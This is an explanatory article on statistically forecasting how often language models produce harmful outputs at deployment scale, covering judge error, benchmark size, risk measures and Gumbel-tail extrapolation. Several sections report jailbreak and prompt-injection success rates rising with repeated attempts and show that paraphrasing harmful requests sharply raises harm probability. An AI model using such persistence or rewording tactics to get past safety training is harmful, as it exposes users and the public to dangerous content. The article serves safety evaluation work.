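# Forecasting how often a language model will produce harmful outputs across many queries: proxy measures and direct query-level estimates

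## Why a small safety test can miss harm that appears in deployment

Before a company releases a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it tests how readily the model produces harmful outputs, such as instructions for a crime or encouragement to self-harm. The test usually covers hundreds or thousands of inputs. After release, the model may process billions of inputs a day, so a failure too rare to show up in the test can happen regularly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer can use the results of a small test to forecast harm over a far larger number of inputs. The answer depends heavily on what the test measures for each input, which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

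### Sampling, judges and harm probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers each time it is asked.

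A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature 1.0, it uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, so two candidates with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1.0 have probabilities of about 98.8% and 1.2% at 0.5. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. In principle, a given input then always produces the same output, but in practice the output can still vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models and labelled each output as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Even under greedy decoding, between 5% and 12% of the requests, depending on the model, changed label across five runs. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the graphics processors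 and to noise in the labelling.

A query is the full input to the model, including the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer may place before the user's text. A benchmark is a fixed set of queries that testers reuse from model to model. StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, contains 313 requests for harmful help, and AdvBench contains 520. The judge is the person or tool that decides which outputs count as harmful. It can be a human moderator or a list of forbidden words, but in large tests it is normally a second language model.

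Once the model, the temperature and the judge are fixed, every query x has a harm probability:

p(x) = Pr[ J(x, o) = 1 ]

Here o is one output sampled from the model in answer to x, and J is 1 if the judge labels that output harmful and 0 otherwise. Jones and colleagues call this quantity the elicitation probability of the query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. For a harmless example, suppose the query asks for a pizza recipe and the judge flags any output that mentions pineapple. If 3 in 1,000 recipes mention it in the long run, the query's "harm" probability is 0.003.

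Nobody can compute p(x) exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, and each would have to be graded. Naive sampling instead estimates p(x) by drawing many outputs and counting the harmful ones. The result depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. For example, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and found no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

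The judge's accuracy matters at least as much, because its errors distort the measured rate most when harm is rare. If a judge flags a share t of the truly harmful outputs and a share f of the harmless ones, the measured rate is f + (t − f) × the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this formula to adjust failure-rate thresholds for imperfect judges. For example, if one output in 10,000 is truly harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will flag about eleven in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same upward bias at low rates and gives a correction for it. The correction needs good estimates of both error rates. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the false-positive rate must be known to within a fraction of one in 10,000, and few testers have hand-checked enough outputs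 to estimate it that precisely.

### What a clean test rules out

If testers sample one output for each of 1,000 queries and a judge that makes no errors finds none harmful, they can say with 95% confidence that the average harm probability across the source of those queries is at most 0.3%. This average, p, is the chance that a query drawn at random from the source gets a harmful output. The chance of a test with no harmful outputs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p reaches about 0.003. In general, after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is well known in medicine, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of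 zero.

A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful outputs is compatible with a true rate of zero, but also with a rate at the 0.3% bound. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a test finds no harmful outputs from a model that does produce them. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test the size of StrongREJECT finds none 73.1% of the time. The table gives Kaur's figures for some other sizes; 520 is the size of AdvBench, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

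| True harm rate | 520 queries | 2,100 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur's paper is partly a defence of benchmarks, and the defence succeeds for harms that occur once in 100 outputs. As the top row shows, a test of 299 queries has less than a 5% chance of missing such a harm. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, keeping the chance of a miss below 5% takes nearly 300,000 queries.

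These figures somewhat overstate how much real benchmarks can show, since they treat the queries as independent. Benchmark writers often produce many queries from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will tend to refuse the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which he calls a first approximation. With 25 queries to a template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 1,000 queries provide roughly as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no harmful outputs rises from 0.3% to about 1%. These calculations also assume that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues rightly treat a mismatch between the two as a separate problem from scale, because the scale problem remains even when the match is perfect.

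Over many queries, the expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. If every query has a one-in-a-million probability of harm and users send a million queries, the expected number is 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1. The chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, since there is a 37% chance of none and some chance of two or more. A footnote in Angell and colleagues' paper confuses the two quantities by setting the second expression approximately equal to 1. The expected number is a good approximation of the chance only when it is far below one. At 100,000 queries the expected number is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%, but at ten million queries the expected number is 10, while the chance cannot exceed 100%. Someone worried about a single catastrophic output needs to know the chance of at least one, whereas the expected number is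 what matters for handling complaints.

Counting queries instead of outputs causes similar confusion. Kaur gives the example of the model card, or published technical description, of Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave an output more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out queries. But Anthropic had sampled five outputs for each query, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore know how many of the queries can produce a harmful output, but can't work out how often a user would see one.

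### Ten thousand outputs per query

Most safety tests sample one output per query, or a handful. Angell and colleagues examined what happens with many more samples. They gave five open-weight models the 313 StrongREJECT queries without any jailbreak (text that an attacker adds to get around a model's safety training). For each query, they generated one output from each model with greedy decoding and then 10,000 at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than three million outputs per model. StrongREJECT's judge, a small language model fine-tuned for grading, scored every output on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful output.

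| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judged by its greedy outputs, Llama-3.1-8B fails on five of 313 queries. With 10,000 tries, it fails on almost three-quarters of them. Olmo-3-7B goes from one query to 56. The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of outputs, so the temperature change may explain part of the increase. It cannot explain all of it, because for every model the share of failed queries kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more outputs at the same temperature.

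The right-hand column counts, roughly, the queries whose harm probability is above one in 10,000. A query at exactly that probability has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 10,000 tries, while a query at one in 100,000 has a chance of about 10%. The column doesn't measure how often the model produces harmful outputs, because a query is counted once whether one of its outputs was harmful or 9,000 were. A query with no harmful outputs in 10,000 tries can still produce them, since the rule of three only gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its harm probability. With more sampling, some of these queries would probably be counted too.

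The ranking of the models also changed. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once they had drawn 1,000 outputs per query. However, their table shows the two models tied under greedy decoding, at five queries each, so it may be more accurate to say that the single-output test could not rank them and would not have helped a developer choose the safer one. After 10,000 outputs, the models differed by ten percentage points.

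Judge errors could account for some of this, because 10,000 outputs per query give even a very good judge many chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, a query that never produced anything harmful would still have a 63% chance of entering the right-hand column. There is also direct evidence that this judge produces false positives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had human raters review 6,642 outputs that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. The paper's totals are inconsistent, but the reading that fits its other remarks is that the raters found only 1,437 of the outputs, about 22%, to be harmful. The paper also warns that heavy sampling accumulates false positives.

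That objection is serious, but it probably does not overturn the result. Most of the outputs in that audit came from queries that an attack had altered, sometimes into near-gibberish, and such attacks produce odd outputs that judges handle badly. Angell and colleagues used plain queries. Their table also shows that false positives added at most 17.9% of queries to the count for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge errs about as often on Llama-3.1-8B, false positives can explain only a small part of that model's 74.0%. That assumption may not hold, since the audit found that judges' accuracy varies from model to model. It is reasonable to treat the exact percentages as uncertain but still accept that many queries that look safe on one try have a small, nonzero probability of producing harm. All five models are also small, and none writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, so the figures do not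 carry over to the frontier models of late 2026.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran a similar experiment that shows more clearly what a shallow test misses. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 queries from another benchmark, AIRBench, sampling 5 outputs per query in one run and 150 in a separate run. The share of outputs that the judge flagged as unsafe hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of queries with at least one flagged output doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 queries with no flagged output in the first run, 790 produced one in the second. With a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing queries rose from 84 to 290. The judge was imperfect (it agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample), but the contrast does not depend on its accuracy. Five outputs for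 each of several thousand queries are enough to estimate the average rate of unsafe outputs, but far too few to find out which queries can fail.

A small test can estimate the average harm rate roughly, provided harm is common enough to appear in the test, but it reveals little about the individual queries that produce rare harm. Sampling each query thousands of times would reveal more, but that already takes three million outputs for one model on one short benchmark, and measuring a harm probability near one in a million would take millions of outputs for a single query. Forecasters therefore have to start from measures that take less compute. The one that takes the least is a benchmark score, the share of queries or outputs that the judge flagged. Jones and colleagues instead gave each query its own number. In most of their experiments, this was a proxy for the harm probability, such as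 the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. Their Gumbel-tail method extrapolates from the highest of these numbers to larger sets of queries. Angell and colleagues estimate the harm probability directly, by importance sampling. They draw outputs from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweight them to recover the probability under the original.

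## Three measures of harm over many queries, and how they come apart

A harm probability describes one query, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider every query that users will send. The developer can combine the harm probabilities of these queries into one figure in several ways, and two models that score the same on one figure can differ greatly on another. Jones and colleagues use three such figures. They assume that users send n queries, x₁ to xₙ, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the model answers each one once.

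### What each measure is for

The worst-query risk is the highest harm probability among the n queries:

max { p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ) }

If the queries are attempted attacks, this measure is the success rate of the most effective one. It matters to a developer who fears that someone will find an attack that works nearly every time and share it.

The behaviour frequency concerns the same danger, but it measures how common such queries are. It is the share of queries in the whole distribution whose harm probability exceeds a threshold τ:

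Pr[ p(x) > τ ]

Jones and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If an attacker tries queries at random, the average number needed to find one above the threshold is one divided by the behaviour frequency. When the model must choose between two answers, as in the multiple-choice questions that Jones and colleagues used to test for power-seeking, greedy decoding picks the harmful answer whenever its probability is above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the behaviour frequency is therefore exactly the share of queries on which the model picks the harmful answer.

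The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

Each factor in the product is the chance that one query gets a harmless output, so the product is the chance that all of them do. This measure is for harms so severe that one case would be a catastrophe. It does not show whether the person who obtained the harmful output could obtain another.

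For ordinary harms, such as insulting replies, the expected number of harmful outputs matters more. This is nμ, where μ is the mean harm probability over the query distribution. A benchmark score based on one output per query estimates μ for that benchmark's queries. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays earlier real conversations with a new model, estimates a similar rate for real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such estimates lose resolution as the behaviour becomes rarer.

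### Two sets with the same mean

Suppose every query in set A has a harm probability of 0.0001. In set B, one query in 10,000 always produces a harmful output and the rest never do. The mean harm probability is 0.0001 in both sets. The table compares them when users send 10,000 random queries.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm probability | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Expected number of harmful outputs | 1 | 1 |
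| Expected aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001 | 1 (in 63% of draws) or 0 (in 37%) |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.00001 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

These two models need different remedies. In set B, a developer can stop the harm by finding the bad query and blocking it. In set A, every query is equally bad, so the developer would have to screen the outputs or retrain the model. An attacker needs about 10,000 tries to get the first harmful output from either set. After that, every try succeeds in set B because the attacker can repeat the bad query, while each further harmful output in set A takes about another 10,000 tries.

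Real models can resemble set A. In experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high harm probability, so a developer who looked only for reliable attacks would have missed the risk.

The expected aggregate risk is the same in both sets because it depends only on the mean. The queries are independent draws, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

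E[ (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)) ] = (1 − μ) × … × (1 − μ) = (1 − μ)ⁿ

The expected aggregate risk is therefore 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which depends only on μ and n. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the same expression for a stream of attacks on randomly chosen harmful requests. This is an expected value because Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk for a particular list of queries, and the risk can differ between lists. It is 63% for every list of 10,000 queries from set A, but for set B it is 100% if the list includes the bad query and zero otherwise.

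Forecasters of aggregate risk cannot ignore the few worst queries, which determine the mean in set B. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. Testers who miss it will estimate the mean as zero, even if they know the exact harm probability of every query they tested. In set A, measuring one query exactly would be enough to find the mean. Sampling a single output per query cannot distinguish the two sets, because each output has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful in both. To tell them apart, testers have to sample the same query many times.

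### Tail quantiles

Jones and colleagues compute all three of their measures from one curve. For each n, the tail quantile Q(n) is the harm probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

Pr[ p(x) ≥ Q(n) ] = 1/n

Q(100) is the 99th percentile of the harm probabilities, and Q(10,000) is the 99.99th. If many queries have the same harm probability, as in sets A and B, we can take Q(n) to be the lowest harm probability among the top 1/n of queries. In set A, Q(n) is 0.0001 for every n. In set B, Q(n) is 0 when n is below 10,000 and 1 when n is 10,000 or more.

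Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries. The actual worst-query risk varies from one draw of n queries to the next, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe Q(n) as a fixed quantity near it. If no two queries have the same harm probability, the chance that all n fall below Q(n) is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. The actual risk is therefore above Q(n) in about 63% of draws, so even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low that often. Jones and colleagues remark that an unbiased forecast should be too low half the time, but that is true of a forecast of the median worst-query risk, which is about Q(1.44n).

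The actual value can also be far from Q(n). In nine draws out of ten, the worst of 10,000 queries lies between Q(3,300) and Q(195,000). If the curve rises steeply over that range, a forecast for a particular deployment could be wrong by a large factor, even with exact knowledge of the curve.

The same curve also gives the behaviour frequency. The forecaster finds the n′ at which Q(n′) equals the threshold τ, and the behaviour frequency is 1/n′. In set B the curve jumps past 0.5 at n′ = 10,000, so the frequency is one in 10,000. In set A the curve never reaches 0.5, so the frequency is zero.

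Aggregate risk takes more work to forecast. Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. For each simulated query, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use the harm probability at that quantile. If the test had m queries, harm probabilities for quantiles below 1 − 1/m come from the test itself and the rest come from the forecast. With a test of 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 simulated queries gets a forecast value. They then put all the simulated harm probabilities into the product formula.

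Tail quantiles are enough to forecast aggregate risk only when harm is concentrated in the tail, as in set B. In set A, the top 0.1% of queries contribute only 0.1% of the mean, so a forecaster who knew only about them would miss nearly all the risk. Their paper argues that forecasting the tail quantiles is sufficient to forecast deployment risk. That is too strong for aggregate risk, as their own procedure shows by taking most of its values from the body of the distribution.

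A test of m queries gives direct information about Q(n) only for n up to roughly m. For larger n the forecaster has to extrapolate, which Jones and colleagues do by transforming the ten highest values in the test and fitting a line to them. This fails on set B if the test misses the bad query, because every harm probability in the test is then zero and no line fitted to those values reaches 1. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a better forecasting method would not solve this, because a test of common queries may reveal almost nothing about how the model handles rare ones.

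### The chance that the worst query crosses a threshold

Because the worst-query risk varies so much between draws, it can be more useful to forecast the chance that it exceeds some threshold than to forecast a single value. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ. Then

Pr[ worst-query risk > τ ] = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The worst of n queries is at or below τ only if all n are. If the queries are independent, the chance of that is the product of their n separate chances, and if they also come from the same distribution, each of those chances is F(τ). The chance that the worst query exceeds τ is therefore 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. With a threshold of 0.5, F(τ) is 0.9999 in set B, so this chance is 63% for 10,000 queries. In set A, F(τ) is 1, so the chance is zero.

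F(τ) is 1 minus the behaviour frequency, b, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. This is the expression for expected aggregate risk with b in place of the mean, and it converts the frequency of reliable attacks into the chance of meeting at least one among n queries. If one query in a million is above the threshold, that chance reaches 5% at about 51,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues estimate F(τ) by the share of test queries at or below τ. This works well for thresholds that many test queries exceed. If only one of 1,000 test queries exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a chance of more than 99.9% that at least one of 10,000 new queries will. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share of queries above the threshold runs from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, and at the low end the chance is only 22%. If no test query exceeds the threshold, the estimate of F is 1, and the formula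 puts the chance at zero for any number of queries. The formula can therefore extend a test's results to more queries, but it needs an extrapolated tail to cover harm probabilities higher than any in the test.

### Users who repeat or reword a request

Angell and colleagues checked the formula by randomly dividing one pool of queries, which made its assumptions hold, at least approximately. The assumptions are less likely to hold with real users, because someone whose request the model refuses may resend or reword it, making the next query depend on the last.

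Repeated queries can make the formulas for aggregate and worst-query risk overestimate the risk. Suppose the 10,000 queries come from 100 users, each of whom picks one query at random and sends it 100 times. In set A, the chance of at least one harmful output is still 63%. In set B, it is about 1%, because harm occurs only if one of the 100 users picked the bad query. Likewise, the n in Angell and colleagues' formula should be 100, the number of separate draws. Repetition doesn't change the expected number of harmful outputs, because averages add up whether or not the queries are independent. In set B the expected number is still 1, but it now comes from a roughly 1% chance of 100 harmful outputs.

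If a user sends a query k times, and each try has probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirmed this exponential decline in the failure rate for individual jailbreak prompts and individual mathematics problems. The average over many queries declines more slowly, because the queries with high harm probabilities produce harmful outputs in the first few tries and the remaining ones have low harm probabilities.

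Feng and colleagues assume that harm probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have still produced nothing harmful after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). One of their simulations sets α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives a mean harm probability of about 9%. With those values, 100 attempts have a 99.99% chance of producing at least one harmful output if each uses a different random request, but only about a 74% chance if they all use the same random request.

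The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Published figures for prompt injection attacks on commercial models, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, show the same slowing. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, in a system that operates a graphical interface and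 without added safeguards. The same assumptions would give almost exactly 100% by the 200th attempt. Large differences in difficulty between targets would explain both gaps, as would attackers using their best ideas first.

It is also hard to infer a mean harm probability from such figures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, and by an informal manual count about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. That would imply a mean harm probability of about 0.5% per answer if all the requests were equally risky, but 42% if some requests always got harmful answers and the others never did. The paper rightly warns that its figure does not estimate the chance of harm per answer.

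Rewording has the opposite effect from repetition and is more worrying, because it can make a forecast too optimistic. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT queries, and estimated the harm probability of every version. Paraphrasing often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the most harmful paraphrase. For 100 of the queries, they then sampled 100 fresh outputs from the original and 100 from its most harmful paraphrase. The table shows the share of originals and of paraphrases that produced at least one harmful output.

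| Model | Original query | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These figures overstate what one rewording achieves, because an ordinary user does not know which paraphrase is the most harmful. But a user can still succeed by rewording the query until something works. That user's later queries no longer come from the distribution that the testers sampled, and the user stops after a success. A value of F estimated from first attempts will then be too high, so the forecast will be too low. Eshra and colleagues stress that a tail probability depends on both the model and the distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt, and left the effect of adaptation to later work.

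Counting users' sessions instead of queries solves part of the problem. The harm probability of a session is the chance that it contains at least one harmful output, however often the user repeats or rewords the request, and sessions by different people are closer to independent than successive queries by the same person. If there are 100 sessions of 100 repeats each, setting μ to the mean harm probability over sessions and n to 100 in 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ gives the correct answers for both sets, 63% and 1%. Counting sessions does not help when users copy one another. If the person who finds the bad query in set B posts it online, thousands of others may send it the same day, and no sample of earlier sessions would have shown how often it would be sent.

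## Extending a small test to a large deployment with extreme value theory

Jones and colleagues forecast harm probabilities higher than any found in a test. They measure how fast the highest probabilities in the test rise as the number of queries grows, and assume that this pattern continues. Engineers reason similarly when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample.

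### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast takes six steps:

1. Measure p, the harm probability or a proxy for it, for each of the m queries in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all queries that score at least as high. This is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on down to 10/m.
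4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points by ordinary least squares, which chooses a and b to make the sum of the squared errors in ln S as small as possible.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, and read off the score.
6. Convert that score back to a probability.

The double logarithm in step 2 maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A harm probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. Every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast stays below 100% no matter how far we extrapolate. A query whose measured p is exactly zero has no finite score, so the test must contain at least ten queries with a nonzero p.

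Step 5 needs a formula. Let Q be the score that one query in n reaches. At that score S is 1/n, so ln S is −ln n, and the equation of the line becomes −ln n = aQ + b. Solving for Q gives

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The forecast harm probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues' paper prints ln n − b instead of the correct ln n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, because the printed formula produces absurd forecasts, as the example below shows.

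Written in terms of p, the same line is

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than 1.

### A worked example

For the judge that flags any pizza recipe with pineapple in it, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a harm probability p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to harm probabilities of about 0.0022 and 0.017.

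The formula gives the same answers. The line through the two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so for 10,000 queries Q is −1.81 and the harm probability is 0.0022. The printed equation reverses the sign of b, which would make the forecast 99%.

The actual method fits ten points instead of two, but in a test of 1,000 queries those points cover the same range, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The example also shows why a single logarithm would not work. The harm probability rose a hundredfold when the number of queries rose tenfold, and continuing that trend would give forecasts of 0.01 at 10,000 queries, 1 at 100,000 and an impossible 100 at a million.

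### What the theory guarantees

The largest of n values drawn independently from one distribution has its own distribution, which moves upward as n grows. To compare its shape at different values of n, statisticians shift and rescale it by amounts that may depend on n. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled distribution settles into a fixed shape as n goes to infinity, that shape must belong to one of three families, whatever distribution the values came from. The rescaled distribution does not always settle, and *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem for forecasters, includes this condition even in its rough summary.

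| Family | Upper tail of the original distribution | Example | A straight line fitted to ln S and extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls off about exponentially, or somewhat faster or slower | Exponential, normal | Works if ln S is already straight |
| Fréchet | Falls off slowly, as a power of the value | Pareto | Tends to run too low |
| Weibull | Stops at an upper limit | Uniform | Tends to run too high |

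The Gumbel family leads to the straight line in step 4. If the largest of n scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance that it is at most x is exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. The same chance is (1 − S(x))ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nS(x)) when S is small. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

ln S(x) = −x/β + μ/β − ln n

For a given n, this is a straight line in x with slope −1/β. But the theorem supports it only over the range where the largest of n scores usually falls, and it allows β to change as n grows. A forecaster who uses the slope from 1,000 queries for 100,000 assumes that β stays the same. Jones and colleagues argue from the Gumbel limit that the tail of the scores follows the straight line, but they do not address this assumption.

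The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its ln S curves downward instead of running straight. Schwarzer and Niekum list it among the tails that violate the method's main assumption. For the pizza example, the table compares the straight line with normally distributed scores that match it at 100 and 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Harm probability, straight line | Harm probability, normal scores |
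|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The straight line is too high by a factor of 2.3 at 100,000 queries and about 3 at a billion. That error is tolerable for a forecast of rare events, and it is on the side of caution. The theorem doesn't guarantee either of these things, because it describes a limit without specifying how large a test must be for the limit to be a good guide.

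### The argument for the Gumbel family

The theorem also doesn't determine which of the three families the scores belong to. Jones and colleagues offer an intuition for expecting Gumbel, based on the scaling laws of model training. A model's loss on a piece of text is −ln of the probability it assigns to that text. Researchers have found that the logarithm of the average loss falls linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Searching n queries for the one most likely to produce a particular harmful text also lowers a loss, −ln p, and Jones and colleagues liken each extra query to an extra training step. If the analogy holds, the highest score should rise linearly with ln n.

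This analogy is a weak argument. Each training step builds on the steps before it, whereas a randomly drawn query is independent of earlier ones. The growth of the highest of n random scores depends only on the distribution of the scores, and it stays linear in ln n only if that distribution has an exponential tail. The analogy therefore assumes what it is supposed to support. Many fitted training laws also include a floor below which the loss does not fall. The equivalent here would be a harm probability that no query exceeds, which would put the scores in the Weibull family. The analogy is closer when p is the probability of one fixed text than when p is the chance that a judge flags any of countless possible outputs.

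A stronger argument applies to harm probabilities close to 1. There −ln p is nearly equal to 1 − p, so the score is nearly −ln(1 − p). Suppose the share of queries with a harm probability within ε of 1 is proportional to εᶜ for some constant c, as it is for small ε under the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues assume. The share of queries scoring above ψ is then proportional to e^(−cψ), so ln S is a straight line with slope −c. But developers mostly need forecasts when no test query has a harm probability near 1, and the slope at a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ need not match the slope at 0.9.

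Only data can justify assuming a straight line. Jones and colleagues estimated harm probabilities by repeated sampling and found that many, but not all, of the resulting tails were roughly straight.

### The log-normal baseline

For comparison, Jones and colleagues made forecasts with a simpler method, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed (equivalently, that −ln p is log-normal). They calculated the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, and from those the expected maximum of n draws. If this had worked as well as the Gumbel-tail method, there would have been little reason to use only the ten highest scores.

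With a thousand scores instead of ten, the baseline is much less sensitive to chance. But it relies on the mean and standard deviation, which mostly describe typical queries, and the worst queries may be of a different kind. Suppose 98% of users ask for a plain pizza, with scores that average −4, and 2% ask for something tropical, with scores that average −2.5. The scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. One query in 100,000 then has a harm probability of at least 0.011, and nearly all of those queries are tropical. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores gives 0.000015, about 700 times too low. A straight line through the true values at one in 100 and one in 1,000 gives 0.063, about six times too high.

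The baseline's forecasts can also be too high, for instance if the scores vary widely but level off near the top. But in Jones and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, they were usually too low.

### Whether ten points reach the tail

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores are the top 1%. In a test of 100, the smallest size that Jones and colleagues used, they are the top 10%, which is not very extreme. If the straight stretch begins further out, the line is fitted to the wrong part of the curve. They acknowledge that a test may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves, and suggest that larger tests improved their forecasts because the ten highest scores were more likely to lie in the tail.

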